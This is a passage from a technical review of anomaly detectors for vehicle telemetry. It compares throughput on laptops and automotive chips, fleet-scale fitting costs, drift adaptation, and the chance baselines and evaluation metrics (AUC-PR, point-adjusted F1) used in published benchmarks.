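| GPU | No limit | 1.00 | 100 | 128 | 100 |
| CPU-MT | 14 | 0.75 | 75 | 111 | 87 |
| CPU-LT | 7 | 0.50 | 50 | 91 | 71 |
| CPU-1T | 1 | 0.25 | 25 | 64 | 50 |

The rules are mechanical, and nobody retunes the detector between tiers:

- Amounts of work, such as the number of trees or histogram bars, become s times the original.
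- Layer width, the number of attention heads and window length become √s times the original.
- The number of layers becomes s^(1/4) times the original.

The software rounds each result to a whole number and keeps at least 8 steps in a window. The square root makes sense because the number of calculations in a layer grows with the square of its width, so halving the width cuts them to about a quarter. The number of layers falls more slowly so that networks with only a few layers don't lose too many.

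These rules only reduce computation for histograms and forests, but they make a neural network narrower, with fewer layers and attention heads. A shorter window also gives a detector less context. The median fault in the AxonAD recording lasts 108 steps, so a 50-step window is more likely than a longer one to lie entirely inside a fault.

ECoLAD calculates throughput by dividing the number of windows by the scoring time. If the software did not time scoring separately, it uses the time of the full run, including fitting. Its reference throughput is 500 windows a second, enough to score every sample of a 500 Hz signal.

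### Results on vehicle data

The table gives AUC-PR at each tier and throughput on one thread. The last column divides that throughput by the reference throughput of 500 to show how many times slower a car's processor could be before the detector fell below the reference. USAD is an autoencoder, TranAD is an attention network, and TimesNet is a convolutional network designed to detect repeating cycles.

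| Detector | GPU | 14 threads | 7 threads | 1 thread | Windows per second, 1 thread | Slowdown it can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.055 | 2,058,696 | 4,117 times |
| COPOD | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 485,549 | 971 times |
| USAD | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 85,785 | 172 times |
| LOF | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 76,420 | 153 times |
| GDN | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 50,583 | 101 times |
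| TranAD | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 27,333 | 55 times |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 19,148 | 38 times |
| Isolation Forest | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 8,015 | 16 times |
| PCA | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 7,516 | 15 times |
| TimesNet | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 1,751 | 3.5 times |

All ten detectors exceed 500 windows a second, so none fails the reference on this recording. This is weak evidence of their speed in a car, because every run used a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip. Özer and colleagues state that the numbers need a correction for each target platform, and leave tests on ECU hardware to future work. The laptop's clock speed is about 13 times that of the 300 MHz AURIX chip. A slowdown by that factor would remove most of the margin for Isolation Forest and PCA and rule out TimesNet. The M3 Max also does more work per clock cycle, so the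 true slowdown is probably much larger.

A detector's speed and accuracy can fall by different amounts when it has less computing power. TimesNet's throughput fell by 84%, from 11,164 windows a second at the top tier to 1,751 on one thread, while its AUC-PR fell by only 12%. A ranking by accuracy alone would not reflect most of this change. On recordings from computer servers, LOF still scored about 193,000 windows a second on one thread, but its AUC-PR halved from 0.145 to 0.073.

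Özer and colleagues therefore class TimesNet as limited by throughput, LOF as limited by accuracy, and HBOS as a method that degrades gracefully. But on the vehicle data, HBOS lost 14% of its AUC-PR, while LOF lost 11%. These differences are small and come from one recording with two training runs, so they don't support a firm classification.

Several other detectors scored about the same after they were shrunk, but this is not reassuring either. The researchers compare the scores with a random baseline of 0.022 for the whole recording. If the faults and the evaluation are confined to the test half, as in the AxonAD test, the baseline is about 0.044. COPOD, USAD, TranAD, OmniAnomaly, Isolation Forest and PCA would then do no better than chance, so shrinking them could hardly make them worse.

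The HBOS speeds should also be treated with caution. Throughput rose from 70,503 windows a second at the top tier to more than two million at the bottom, a factor of 29. The researchers attribute this to fewer histogram bars, but they reduced the number of bars only by a factor of four. A start-up delay, such as compiling code on first use, may have affected only the slower run. At two million windows a second, the whole recording takes about 0.04 seconds, so even a short interruption would distort the result.

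### Measurements on embedded chips

Few published timings come from chips that could fit in a car. *Characterization of Neural Networks Automatically Mapped on Automotive-grade Microcontrollers* (2021) timed a recurrent autoencoder on three automotive chips from the SPC58 family. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (Angioli, Persson and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose microcontroller and recordings of toy cars' motor noise. *Fully Autonomous Z-Score-Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs* (2026) monitored the electric current of a household appliance. Khandelwal and Shreejith's unsupervised detector looks for attacks in sequences of CAN identifiers and ignores the message data. None of the four detects faults in vehicle telemetry, but their timings roughly indicate how fast such chips are.

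| Chip | Detector | Time | Memory or energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM32 microcontroller | Distance from the mean in standard deviations | 0.02–0.04 ms per value | Not stated |
| Cortex-M4F microcontroller | Fixed recurrent network with Mahalanobis distance | 0.32 ms per inference | 24 KB model, 0.024 mJ |
| SPC58 car chips | Recurrent autoencoder | 6, 8 and 11 ms per inference | 25 KB program memory, 4 KB working memory |
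| Zynq UltraScale+ with programmable logic | Convolutional autoencoder with 8-bit numbers | 0.42 ms per 100 messages | 1.1 mJ |

The car chips take 6 to 11 milliseconds per inference, so they could score 91 to 167 windows a second, well below ECoLAD's reference of 500. The autoencoder would take 6 to 11% of the processor's time at 10 Hz and at least 60% at 100 Hz, where the slowest chip could not keep up. The network is small and needs only 4 KB of working memory, so processor time would run out before memory.

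The Cortex-M4F result shows how much a different design can reduce computation. Angioli and colleagues feed the signal into a recurrent network with fixed connections and use the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the network's state is from its usual states. They connect the neurons in a ring, so the software passes values between them by shifting a list by one place. The usual method, a full matrix, takes 4,096 multiplications per step for 64 neurons. They also calculate the distance once at the end of a recording instead of at every step.

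The recurrent network is 75.9 times as fast as the benchmark's reference autoencoder, which must therefore take about 24 milliseconds. With identical inputs, it is only 6.9 times as fast. The rest of the speedup comes from simpler inputs, because the recurrent network retains information from earlier sound frames, while the autoencoder needs five frames at once. The recurrent network reached an AUC-ROC of 0.869, above the benchmark's target of 0.85. HBOS, COPOD and PCA, the detectors that need the least computation, all missed that target.

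Programmable logic is much faster than the car chips, but it needs more power, most of it to keep the hardware on. At 1.1 millijoules per block of messages, 100 blocks a second would use only 0.11 watts, but Khandelwal and Shreejith measured 2.61 watts with the detector idle and 3.11 watts with it active.

Moving a network to a small chip can also change its scores. Khandelwal and Shreejith stored the network's numbers in 8 bits to save memory and time, which changed the reconstruction errors. Using attack-free data, they had to raise the alarm threshold from 68 to 73 for one car model and from 49 to 52 for another. For one type of attack on the first model, recall fell from 96.8% to 94.2%. The network's accuracy in the car can therefore differ from its accuracy in a laptop test.

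Benmachiche and colleagues say Isolation Forest also fits on small devices, citing less than 160 KB of memory and a time of less than 50 milliseconds. They recommend it for the most constrained microcontrollers, although 160 KB exceeds the 100 KB they describe as usual. Fifty milliseconds would be fast enough at 10 Hz but not at 100 Hz.

### Three different times for Isolation Forest

Three papers from the Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen group report Isolation Forest run times that differ by a factor of ten on the same type of laptop. Their results for OmniAnomaly also differ.

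| Test | Recording | Isolation Forest, ms per window | OmniAnomaly, ms per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECoLAD, one thread | 19 channels, 80,000 steps | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| AxonAD | 19 channels, 80,000 steps | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| STREAM-VAE | 8 channels, 40,000 steps | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Model size probably explains the difference in times between the ECoLAD and AxonAD tests. In its one-thread test, ECoLAD uses a quarter as many trees and takes about a quarter of the time (0.12 against 0.46). OmniAnomaly's times differ by a similar factor, 3.6, which fits a network with half the width. The hardware settings also differ, so the match may be partly luck.

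In the STREAM-VAE test, Isolation Forest took 52.1 seconds to process 40,000 records, and none of the other ten detectors took less. Such different methods are unlikely to need the same minimum time, so the figures probably include about 50 seconds of shared work, such as preparing overlapping windows or calculating results. Model size cannot explain the figures, because that recording has fewer channels and should be quicker to score.

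*STREAM-VAE* reports 2.45 milliseconds per window for its own detector, or 408 windows a second. That rate is below the ECoLAD reference even on a laptop. Excluding 52 seconds of shared work, the detector would take about 1.1 milliseconds per window, or 870 windows a second. Shared work does not fully explain the difference from ECoLAD, because OmniAnomaly would still take about 2.1 milliseconds without it, 40 times as long as in ECoLAD. Different network sizes or software may explain the rest.

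The scoring times in *Surprised by Attention* are not directly comparable, because Isolation Forest's includes fitting and AxonAD's does not. The paper gives 0.069 milliseconds for AxonAD and 0.46 for Isolation Forest, but lists AxonAD's 334 seconds of fitting separately. Fitting and scoring together took about 340 seconds for AxonAD and 37 for Isolation Forest. AxonAD could still be faster once it is in a car, but these figures do not show by how much.

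All three tests also process a whole recording at once, whereas a car receives one window at a time. Suppose each call to the scoring software has a fixed overhead of 2 milliseconds. This is negligible when one call scores 40,000 windows, but with one call per window it adds 2 milliseconds to every score and by itself limits throughput to 500 windows a second. A useful test would run the compiled detector on the intended chip, one window at a time, with the ECU's other software running, and report the slowest window as well as the average.

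### What a fit costs for one car and for a million

Fitting times vary far more than scoring times. In the STREAM-VAE test, Isolation Forest took 0.7 seconds to fit, the attention-based forecaster 169, STREAM-VAE 262, GDN 456 and SIS-VAE 1,082. Each time covers one fit with settings already chosen. Choosing STREAM-VAE's settings with 20 tuning trials could take about an hour and a half if every trial ran to the end.

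A carmaker that fitted AxonAD separately to each of a million vehicles would need

334 s × 1,000,000 ≈ 334 million seconds ≈ 10.6 years

of computing on one such laptop. A hundred laptops would take 39 days, and each refit would cost the same again. STREAM-VAE would need 8.3 machine-years, but Isolation Forest only about eight days.

Scoring the same fleet on a backend is much easier. If 5% of the cars are driving at any moment and each sends ten windows a second, the servers receive 500,000 windows a second. At 0.069 milliseconds per window, about 35 laptops could score them as they arrive. Those laptops would need almost four months to refit AxonAD for every vehicle.

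Even the estimate of 10.6 machine-years is based on very little data per car. AxonAD's training half has 40,000 steps, or just over an hour of driving at 10 Hz, so it cannot cover both summer and winter. If each car had 100 hours of data and fitting time grew in proportion, the total would be about 950 machine-years.

The car could do the fitting itself. On a processor 100 times slower than the laptop, the 334-second fit would take more than nine hours, which is possible overnight if the car keeps a computer powered. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Khandelwal and Shreejith's autoencoder has 47,425 parameters, which take up 47 KB at 8 bits each. Training usually stores four 32-bit numbers for each parameter: its value, its gradient and two running averages. That comes to about 760 KB before any intermediate results, far more than a small ECU has free.

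### One model for the fleet, or one for each car

Training a single model for all vehicles of the same type takes the least computing. Even if a carmaker trained AxonAD on 100 hours from each of 1,000 cars, the fit would take less than one machine-year, and every vehicle could use the result. A shared model can also learn from rare conditions that most cars never meet. More data can raise the share of alarms that are correct, as it did in the test-bench study by Correia and colleagues. But healthy vehicles differ, so a model broad enough for all of them may miss a small fault in one.

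Per-vehicle calibration keeps the shared model but adjusts its scores to each car. With AxonAD, each car has to store only two medians, two interquartile ranges and a threshold. Scoring an hour of 10 Hz driving data to find these five numbers takes about 2.5 seconds on the laptop, compared with 334 seconds for a new fit. Calibrating a million vehicles would take about 29 machine-days, or almost no extra computing if the cars already calculate the scores.

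Calibration cannot correct a relation the model has learned wrongly for a particular car. If one healthy car's steering response consistently scores high, raising the threshold stops the false alarms but also makes the detector less sensitive to every fault. A car that already has a fault during calibration gets a threshold too high to detect that fault. *STREAM-VAE* lists per-vehicle calibration as a limitation because the right values may shift between vehicles and environments.

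Federated training fits a model to data from many cars without collecting their raw telemetry. Each car trains the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a server, which combines them and returns the updated model. This protects privacy, but the training has to run in the car.

Gyftodimos, Chiotis and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this on CAN data. A small attention network converts every 15 messages into 64 numbers, and decision trees estimate the share of normal messages and of three types of attack. The server cannot average trees as it could the numbers in a neural network, so each participant trains new trees to correct the shared model's remaining errors, and the server adds those that perform best. Over three rounds, the average validation error fell from 0.035 to 0.024, and accuracy on the participants' test data was 88% and 89%.

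This is an early demonstration with only two simulated participants, which held data from different ECUs instead of different cars. The final squared error on test data was 0.13, more than five times the validation error, and the researchers do not explain the gap. They describe the method as suitable for ECUs with limited resources but give no running times. Each round can add trees, which makes the model slower. The trees also need labelled attacks to train on, and no equivalent labelled examples exist for unknown faults.

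Simpler detectors are easier to combine. Angioli and colleagues fit their detector by adding up one matrix over all training recordings and inverting it once. Cars with the same fixed network could each send their own matrix to a server, which could add them to get exactly the model it would get from all the data. Nobody appears to have tried this on vehicles, and the server would add a matrix from a faulty car without detecting the fault.

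### Why a fitted detector goes out of date

A software update can change a car's normal behaviour. For example, if an update makes an electric car brake harder when the driver releases the accelerator, a detector fitted before the update may raise an alarm each time the driver does so. With four updates a year, refitting AxonAD separately for each of a million cars would take about 42 machine-years annually. A shared model would need only four fits a year for each vehicle type.

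The carmaker can avoid this burst of false alarms by refitting the detector on test drives with the new software and releasing the two together. If it waits for data from customers' cars, any fault that the update introduced would be present in all those recordings, and the refitted detector would learn it as normal. Comparing updated cars with those still on the old version can help show whether the update caused a rise in scores. The update is the likely cause if scores jump in all updated cars on the same day, whereas a rise in only one car suggests a problem with that car.

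Ageing and seasons change normal behaviour more slowly. Batteries gain internal resistance, tyres wear, and cold oil makes an engine harder to turn. The STREAM-VAE recording covers only several days, so it cannot show how the detector would perform in another season. Siddiqui and Khendek, whose detector monitors the memory and processor use of server programs, warn that a model can do well on its original data and then miss more anomalies when the workload changes. Benmachiche and colleagues found that few methods handle such drift on the device. Most assume that normal behaviour stays the same or depend on retraining in the cloud.

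Online adaptation updates the detector a little with each new drive, which avoids large refits. It has a risk of its own, because a network that trains only on summer driving for six months can lose what it learned about winter. It can also adapt to a fault. A detector that corrects only for a slowly changing average shows how this happens. After each day, it moves its baseline b towards the measured residual r:

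b ← b + (r − b) / τ

A larger τ, in days, means slower adaptation. If a sensor drifts by c degrees a day, the gap between residual and baseline grows only until it reaches cτ. If the residual also rises and falls by A degrees over the year, adaptation reduces that swing to

Aωτ / √(1 + ω²τ²), with ω = 2π/365

In this example, a battery temperature sensor drifts by 0.01 °C a day. In healthy cars, the residual swings by 1 °C either way over the year because the model does not include the weather. The detector raises an alarm at a gap of 0.8 °C.

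| τ | Seasonal gap in a healthy car | Gap caused by the drift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.46 °C | 0.30 °C | No false alarms, and the drift never triggers one |
| 100 days | 0.86 °C | 1.00 °C | The drift triggers an alarm, but so does the season in healthy cars |

With τ at 30 days, the two gaps together reach at most 0.76 °C. After a year the sensor is off by 3.65 °C, and the detector still hasn't raised an alarm. Slower adaptation lets the detector find the drift but causes false alarms every summer and winter. No choice of τ separates drift from seasonal change well, because both take months.

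Adding outside temperature as a channel can help separate the seasonal swing from the drift. The model could then predict the swing, and the detector would need little or no adaptation. The carmaker could also keep a frozen copy of the original baseline and limit how far the adapted one may move from it. A limit of 2 °C would allow for the seasonal swing in this example and still expose the drift within the first year. Ordinary ageing would eventually push the baseline to the limit too, so a technician would have to inspect the car before anyone reset the baseline.

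## What the published accuracy tests show

The published accuracy figures are hard to compare because researchers test on very different data. Some alter recordings of normal operation, some inject faults into running hardware, and some label data from real vehicles with what happened to them. Many also use data from computer servers or spacecraft.

### What each kind of test data can show

The easiest test changes numbers in a healthy recording, as *STREAM-VAE* does. The researcher knows when each fault starts and which channels it affects, so the test can measure detection delay and recall for each fault type. But the car in the recording cannot react to the fault. If the researcher freezes the speed channel afterwards, the recorded gear shifts stay the same. In a real car, a controller relying on the frozen speed might shift at the wrong moment, which would change other channels too. *STREAM-VAE*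 describes its injected faults as physically consistent and similar to those in the field, but the data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check this.

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a controller to a real-time simulation of the rest of the car, so the system can react to faults. In *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation*, Abboush, Knieke and Rausch (2026) altered the signals between a prototype engine controller and a simulated petrol car. They injected nine types of fault, including stuck values, delays and lost messages, and 15 pairs of simultaneous faults. When the engine-speed signal stuck, the engine went from 750 to 2,300 rpm. Lost messages from the accelerator pedal had no visible effect at first, but later made the car jerk.

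These recordings show how a fault spreads through the control software. They are of little use for measuring false alarms, because only two of the 50 are fault-free, one for each driving scenario. The faults also come from an engineer's list, and a real fault such as a corroded connector might not behave like any of them.

Field data can contain faults that nobody thought of, but labelling them is difficult. The *SCANIA Component X dataset* (2024) combines operating data from trucks with repair records for one undisclosed engine component. A repair record shows that a workshop acted, but not when the fault began. The dataset is therefore better suited to testing warnings weeks ahead than to measuring detection delays of a few seconds. *Surprised by Attention* does not state whether the 30 labelled faults in the AxonAD test recording occurred naturally. They belong to the same six types that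 *STREAM-VAE* injects.

Public server data make it possible to compare many detectors, but the ranking may not carry over to vehicles. Özer and colleagues ran the same ten detectors on server data and on a vehicle recording. OmniAnomaly, USAD and PCA scored highest on the server data, with AUC-PRs of 0.504, 0.469 and 0.448, but none of them exceeded 0.041 on the vehicle recording. HBOS rose from sixth on the server data to first on the vehicle recording, and LOF rose from last to third.

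Tests on spacecraft data show that detectors can have trouble telling anomalies from unusual but harmless events, a problem that vehicle tests usually don't reveal. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, separate anomalies from "rare nominal events", such as planned manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. In one mission, 613 of the 644 labelled events were rare nominal events and only 31 were anomalies. A version of Isolation Forest scored 0.949 out of 1 on a small group of channels from this mission, but most of the events it had to find were harmless. No detector could accurately pick out the nine anomalies in the test when scored on anomalies alone.

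Cars also have rare but normal events, such as an emergency stop or the first trip with a trailer. If a test labels these events as anomalies, a high score may only mean that the detector flags unusual driving. If the test labels them as normal, flagging them counts as a false alarm.

### EngineAD: 25 trucks and nine detectors

EngineAD, the truck-engine dataset, has separate results for each vehicle. Hojjati and colleagues cut six months of recordings, from August to February, into five-minute segments with one row per second. They reduced the 13 sensor readings in each row to eight principal components, which left 2,400 numbers per segment.

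The team trained every detector separately for each truck, on 70% of that truck's normal segments. The test set contained the remaining 30% and all the anomalous segments. For detectors that needed a threshold, the team set it at the score that 5% of the training segments exceeded. The table gives F1 scores for the whole fleet and four of the trucks.

| Detector | Main idea | Fleet average | Truck 19 | Truck 7 | Truck 10 | Truck 25 |
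|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Distance from one centre | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Isolation Forest | Random cuts | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| One-class SVM | Boundary around normal data | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| LOF | Local density | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| COPOD | Rare values in each input | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
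| HBOS | Histogram for each input | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| SOD | Outliers in subsets of inputs | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Deep SVDD | Neural network with a sphere around normal data | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The detectors' average scores differ by only 0.01, but K-means scores range from 0.21 to 0.93 across trucks. K-means scored below 0.5 on seven trucks and above 0.8 on three. The researchers describe these results as ranging from "highly effective" to "near-random", and conclude that the anomalies on some trucks are very subtle or closely resemble normal operation.

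F1 cannot show this by itself because it also depends on how many of the test segments are anomalous. Let π be that share. A rule that flags every segment has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

K-means' F1 scores range from 0.21 to 0.93. Flagging every test segment as anomalous would give the same two scores for a truck with 12% anomalous segments and one with 87%, respectively.

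The detectors probably did not flag everything, since the threshold was meant to flag about 5% of healthy segments. For a recall r and a false-positive rate f, the general formula is

F1 = 2πr / (πr + (1 − π)f + π)

| Anomalous share of test segments | F1 if every segment is flagged | F1 if 5% are flagged at random | F1 with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
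| 12% | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| 87% | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The last column describes a detector that works equally well on every truck, yet its F1 ranges from 0.26 to 0.94, so differences in the share of anomalous segments could produce most of the spread in the EngineAD results. An F1 of 0.93 requires a recall of at least 87%, so the detectors found most of the anomalous segments on truck 19. But if that truck's test set had few healthy segments, the score is weak evidence about false alarms.

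The paper does not report what share of any truck's segments was anomalous. It calls the test set "balanced", but keeping all the anomalous segments and only 30% of the normal ones does not guarantee equal shares. If 10% of a truck's segments were anomalous, the share in the test set would be 27%. If the test sets were half anomalous, flagging every segment would give an F1 of 0.67, slightly above every detector's average. A detector with an F1 of 0.65 could still be far more useful than a permanent alarm, because at a 5% false-positive rate it would find about half the anomalous segments.

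The paper lists the data as available on request, but the *Datasets* page of McGill iSMART, the researchers' laboratory, now links to a public download. Anyone can therefore check the shares by counting the labels in each truck's file, which would show how much of the spread in F1 the shares explain. Recall and false-positive rates for each truck would show whether some faults are really harder to detect than others.

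Those rates would also help explain the autoencoder's results. It did better than the others on truck 25 but worse on truck 7. Hojjati and colleagues credit its capacity to learn complex patterns, but it may simply have raised more flags. Its roughly five million weights could fit the training segments so closely that new healthy segments would have larger errors, and more than 5% of them would exceed the threshold. Extra flags can raise F1 on a truck where a detector misses most anomalies and lower it where the detector already finds them.

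EngineAD also provides little information about sensor and wiring faults, because the team's data cleaning removed much of the evidence a broken sensor would leave. The team clipped values outside the known operating ranges, filled gaps by interpolation and discarded segments that still had missing readings. The seasons may also have affected the results. If a truck was healthy in autumn and developed a fault in January, a detector could tell the two periods apart partly by the colder weather.

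### How point adjustment rewards random flags

Point-adjusted F1 counts a whole fault as found after a single flag. This is reasonable for recall, since one alarm can be enough to send a car to a workshop, but it inflates precision because one lucky flag can count as a hundred correct ones while each false flag still counts as one.

Suppose a test has 40,000 steps and 16 faults of 108 steps each. A random detector flags 1% of all steps. The chance that it hits a given fault at least once is

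1 − 0.99¹⁰⁸ ≈ 0.66

After adjustment, the expected number of steps counted as correctly flagged is therefore about 1,140 instead of 17. The detector also flags about 380 healthy steps. Its precision becomes 0.75, its recall 0.66 and its F1 0.70. Without the adjustment, its F1 would be 0.016. Flagging 2% of steps at random would score higher, with an adjusted F1 of 0.76.

AxonAD and LSTM-AD, a recurrent forecaster, both have a point-adjusted F1 of 0.533 on the Mercedes-Benz recording. But AxonAD's AUC-PR, which measures how well a detector ranks faulty steps, is more than three times as high (0.285 versus 0.082). In the example, random flags score higher than either detector because they are scattered and fall within many faults. A real detector's flags tend to come in runs, so the same number of flags may fall within fewer faults.

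Detector rankings also reverse between measures on public data. On the 180 series in the AxonAD study, the detector M2N2 has the highest point-adjusted F1 (0.876, against 0.698 for AxonAD) but a lower AUC-PR than AxonAD (0.319 against 0.437). Zhong and colleagues recommend measures that compare whole intervals instead, though these also have weaknesses.

| Measure | What it rewards | AxonAD | LSTM-AD |
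|---|---|---|---|
| Point-adjusted F1 | At least one flag in each fault | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Range-F1 | Overlap between flagged and labelled intervals | 0.328 | 0.139 |
| Affiliation-F1 | Flags close in time to a fault | 0.715 | 0.723 |
| VUS-PR | Good ranking, with tolerance at the edges of faults | 0.157 | 0.083 |

Zhong and colleagues found that one common range-based F1 score stays below its maximum even when detection is perfect. They consider affiliation measures and VUS-PR more suitable for long anomalies. They found little distortion in AUC-PR for short anomalies, although AUC-PR often failed to separate good detectors from poor ones.

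On the vehicle recording, six detectors have an Affiliation-F1 of exactly 0.680, with no variation between training runs. Because the evaluation uses the labels to pick thresholds, 0.680 may be roughly what a detector gets by flagging almost everything. If so, AxonAD's Affiliation-F1 of 0.715 is only slightly better than flagging almost everything, although AxonAD clearly leads on Range-F1 and VUS-PR.

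### What counts as chance on the Mercedes-Benz recording

AUC-PR avoids point adjustment, but its scores must be compared with the correct chance level. The ECoLAD and AxonAD studies appear to use the same recording, although neither paper states this. Both describe 80,000 steps, 19 channels and a split after 40,000 steps, and both report an AUC-PR of 0.041 for Isolation Forest, TranAD and OmniAnomaly.

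Özer and colleagues give an anomalous share of 0.02184 and use 0.022 as the chance level. Across 80,000 steps, this share means about 1,747 anomalous steps. According to *Surprised by Attention*, however, all 30 faults lie in the test half. If the evaluation covers only that half, the chance level is

1,747 / 40,000 ≈ 0.044

The figure of 0.022 is unlikely to describe the test half, because that would mean only 874 anomalous steps. The median fault lasts 108 steps, so unless many faults overlap, the longer half of the faults would total at least 1,620 steps, or 0.04 of the test half. The minimum rises to 1,926 when the longest fault, at 292 steps, and the shorter faults are included. This is slightly more than 1,747, so some faults probably overlap or the two studies use slightly different labels.

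The Event-F1 results suggest that the AxonAD evaluation covered only the test half. Isolation Forest, TranAD and OmniAnomaly all score 0.086, and USAD scores 0.087. These scores are so close that they look like a minimum, which even a useless detector can reach at its best threshold by flagging nearly everything. Such a detector finds every fault, and if the measure counts precision in time steps, its precision equals the anomalous share of the data, π. Its F1 is then 2π / (1 + π), which is 0.084 for the test half's share of 0.044, but only 0.043 for the share of 0.022 across both halves.

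These four detectors also have AUC-ROCs between 0.459 and 0.472, so they rank faulty steps slightly worse than random scoring. This is consistent with an AUC-PR just below 0.044, but the AUC-ROCs are weaker evidence because the two measures can disagree. For example, SIS-VAE has a lower AUC-ROC than LSTM-AD but a higher AUC-PR. The researchers timed their detectors on all 80,000 steps, so they may have evaluated them on the whole recording, but that would make the Event-F1 results hard to explain.

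The table shows how many times better than chance each detector would be at the two levels. The first three AUC-PR values come from the AxonAD study and the rest from ECoLAD's top tier.

| Detector | AUC-PR | Times chance if all steps count (0.022) | Times chance if only the test half counts (0.044) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxonAD | 0.285 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| SIS-VAE | 0.128 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| LSTM-AD | 0.082 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
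| HBOS | 0.064 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| TimesNet | 0.057 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| LOF | 0.055 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| GDN | 0.051 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Isolation Forest, USAD, TranAD, OmniAnomaly | 0.041 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| PCA | 0.037 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| COPOD | 0.035 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

AxonAD and SIS-VAE score well above chance whichever chance baseline is used, and AxonAD's AUC-PR is 2.2 times that of SIS-VAE. Özer and colleagues state that USAD, TranAD and OmniAnomaly perform at about 1.9 times chance, but this is true only if all 80,000 steps count. They also claim that lightweight classical detectors stay above the random baseline. If that baseline is 0.044, only HBOS and LOF exceed it, and by small margins.

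Those margins are unreliable because the recording has only 30 faults. Neighbouring steps within a fault are not independent, so a detector that happens to rank one or two long faults highly can gain an AUC-PR lead this large. HBOS's first place in the ECoLAD test is therefore weak evidence that single-channel values reveal many of these faults.

### Simple against deep detectors

Researchers disagree about whether neural networks find anomalies better than simple methods, partly because older benchmarks contained trivial anomalies, wrong labels and unrealistic proportions of anomalies. Liu and Paparrizos published TSB-AD, a benchmark of more than 1,000 curated series, in 2024 to correct such problems. According to Hojjati and colleagues' summary of the results, simple statistical methods often outperformed advanced networks. Foundation models, which train on large collections of time series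 before seeing the test data, did well mainly on point anomalies.

The 180 public series in the AxonAD study are the multivariate part of TSB-AD. On these series, some neural networks clearly beat Isolation Forest, but others did not. Isolation Forest had an average AUC-PR of 0.210, less than half of AxonAD's. OmniAnomaly and USAD also scored well above it, but LSTM-AD was only slightly better at 0.248, and TimesNet was worse at 0.201. Each detector's results also varied widely between series, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.4. A good average across servers, spacecraft and other systems is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work on one particular car.

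Kotowski and colleagues found that the best method can differ even between two spacecraft. They used an F-score that gives precision more weight than recall. On a small group of channels from one mission, a forecasting network scored 0.786, finding 42% of the events with almost no false detections. The best simple method, a limit at five standard deviations from the mean, scored 0.253, and Isolation Forest scored below 0.001 because it raised many false detections. On the other mission, Isolation Forest scored highest on the small group of channels and the five-standard-deviation limit scored highest on the full set. Many of that mission's events were sudden, obvious changes caused by commands, and the network could not forecast them.

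The vehicle results are just as mixed. Several networks beat Isolation Forest by a wide margin on *STREAM-VAE*'s injected faults, while the nine EngineAD detectors scored almost the same. The only networks in the EngineAD test were an autoencoder and Deep SVDD, and both received each segment as one long list of numbers. The test included no forecaster, attention network or graph network, so it cannot show whether modelling the order of samples or the links between sensors would help. This weakens the support for simple methods that Hojjati and colleagues see in the similar scores.

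Hojjati (2023), in *Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection with Temporal Self-Supervision and Graphs*, reported that a graph-based network outperformed other leading models at identifying vehicle data that signal a future failure. The EngineAD comparison does not include that network, although both studies come from the same group. Running it on the public EngineAD data would be a useful test, but its principal components mix the sensors and discard some of the relations a graph would model.

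In their survey, Zhong and colleagues recommend attention-based networks where accuracy matters most and simple methods where computing power is scarce. The vehicle evidence supports a narrower distinction based on the type of fault. Simple methods can be about as accurate as networks when a fault shifts the values in a segment far from normal, as a worn engine part may do over five minutes. Networks that use the order of samples have their clearest advantage on injected faults that stay within each channel's valid range. That advantage was measured on proprietary recordings with artificial faults, so it may be smaller on faults that develop in ordinary use.

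## The evidence needed before a detector is given a safety role

Whether a detector is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm, so an accuracy score alone is not sufficient evidence. A workshop can tolerate mistakes that would be dangerous in a system that controls the brakes. A carmaker therefore needs more evidence before giving a detector more authority over the car.

### Three roles

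A detector's least demanding role is to give maintenance advice. It flags a car, and a technician examines the car days later. A detector can also warn the driver, or the remote operator of a driverless vehicle, who then decides what to do. The most demanding role is as a safety mechanism, where the alarm directly puts the car into a safe state, for example by switching to a backup controller, reducing torque or stopping the car.

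| Role | Cost of a missed fault | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance advice | A breakdown that would also have happened without the detector | An unnecessary inspection |
| Warning | The driver continues in a faulty car, perhaps reassured by the lack of a warning | A distraction or needless stop, and less trust in the next warning |
| Safety mechanism | An accident, if the rest of the design relied on the detector | The car brakes, loses power or gives up its main controller for no reason |

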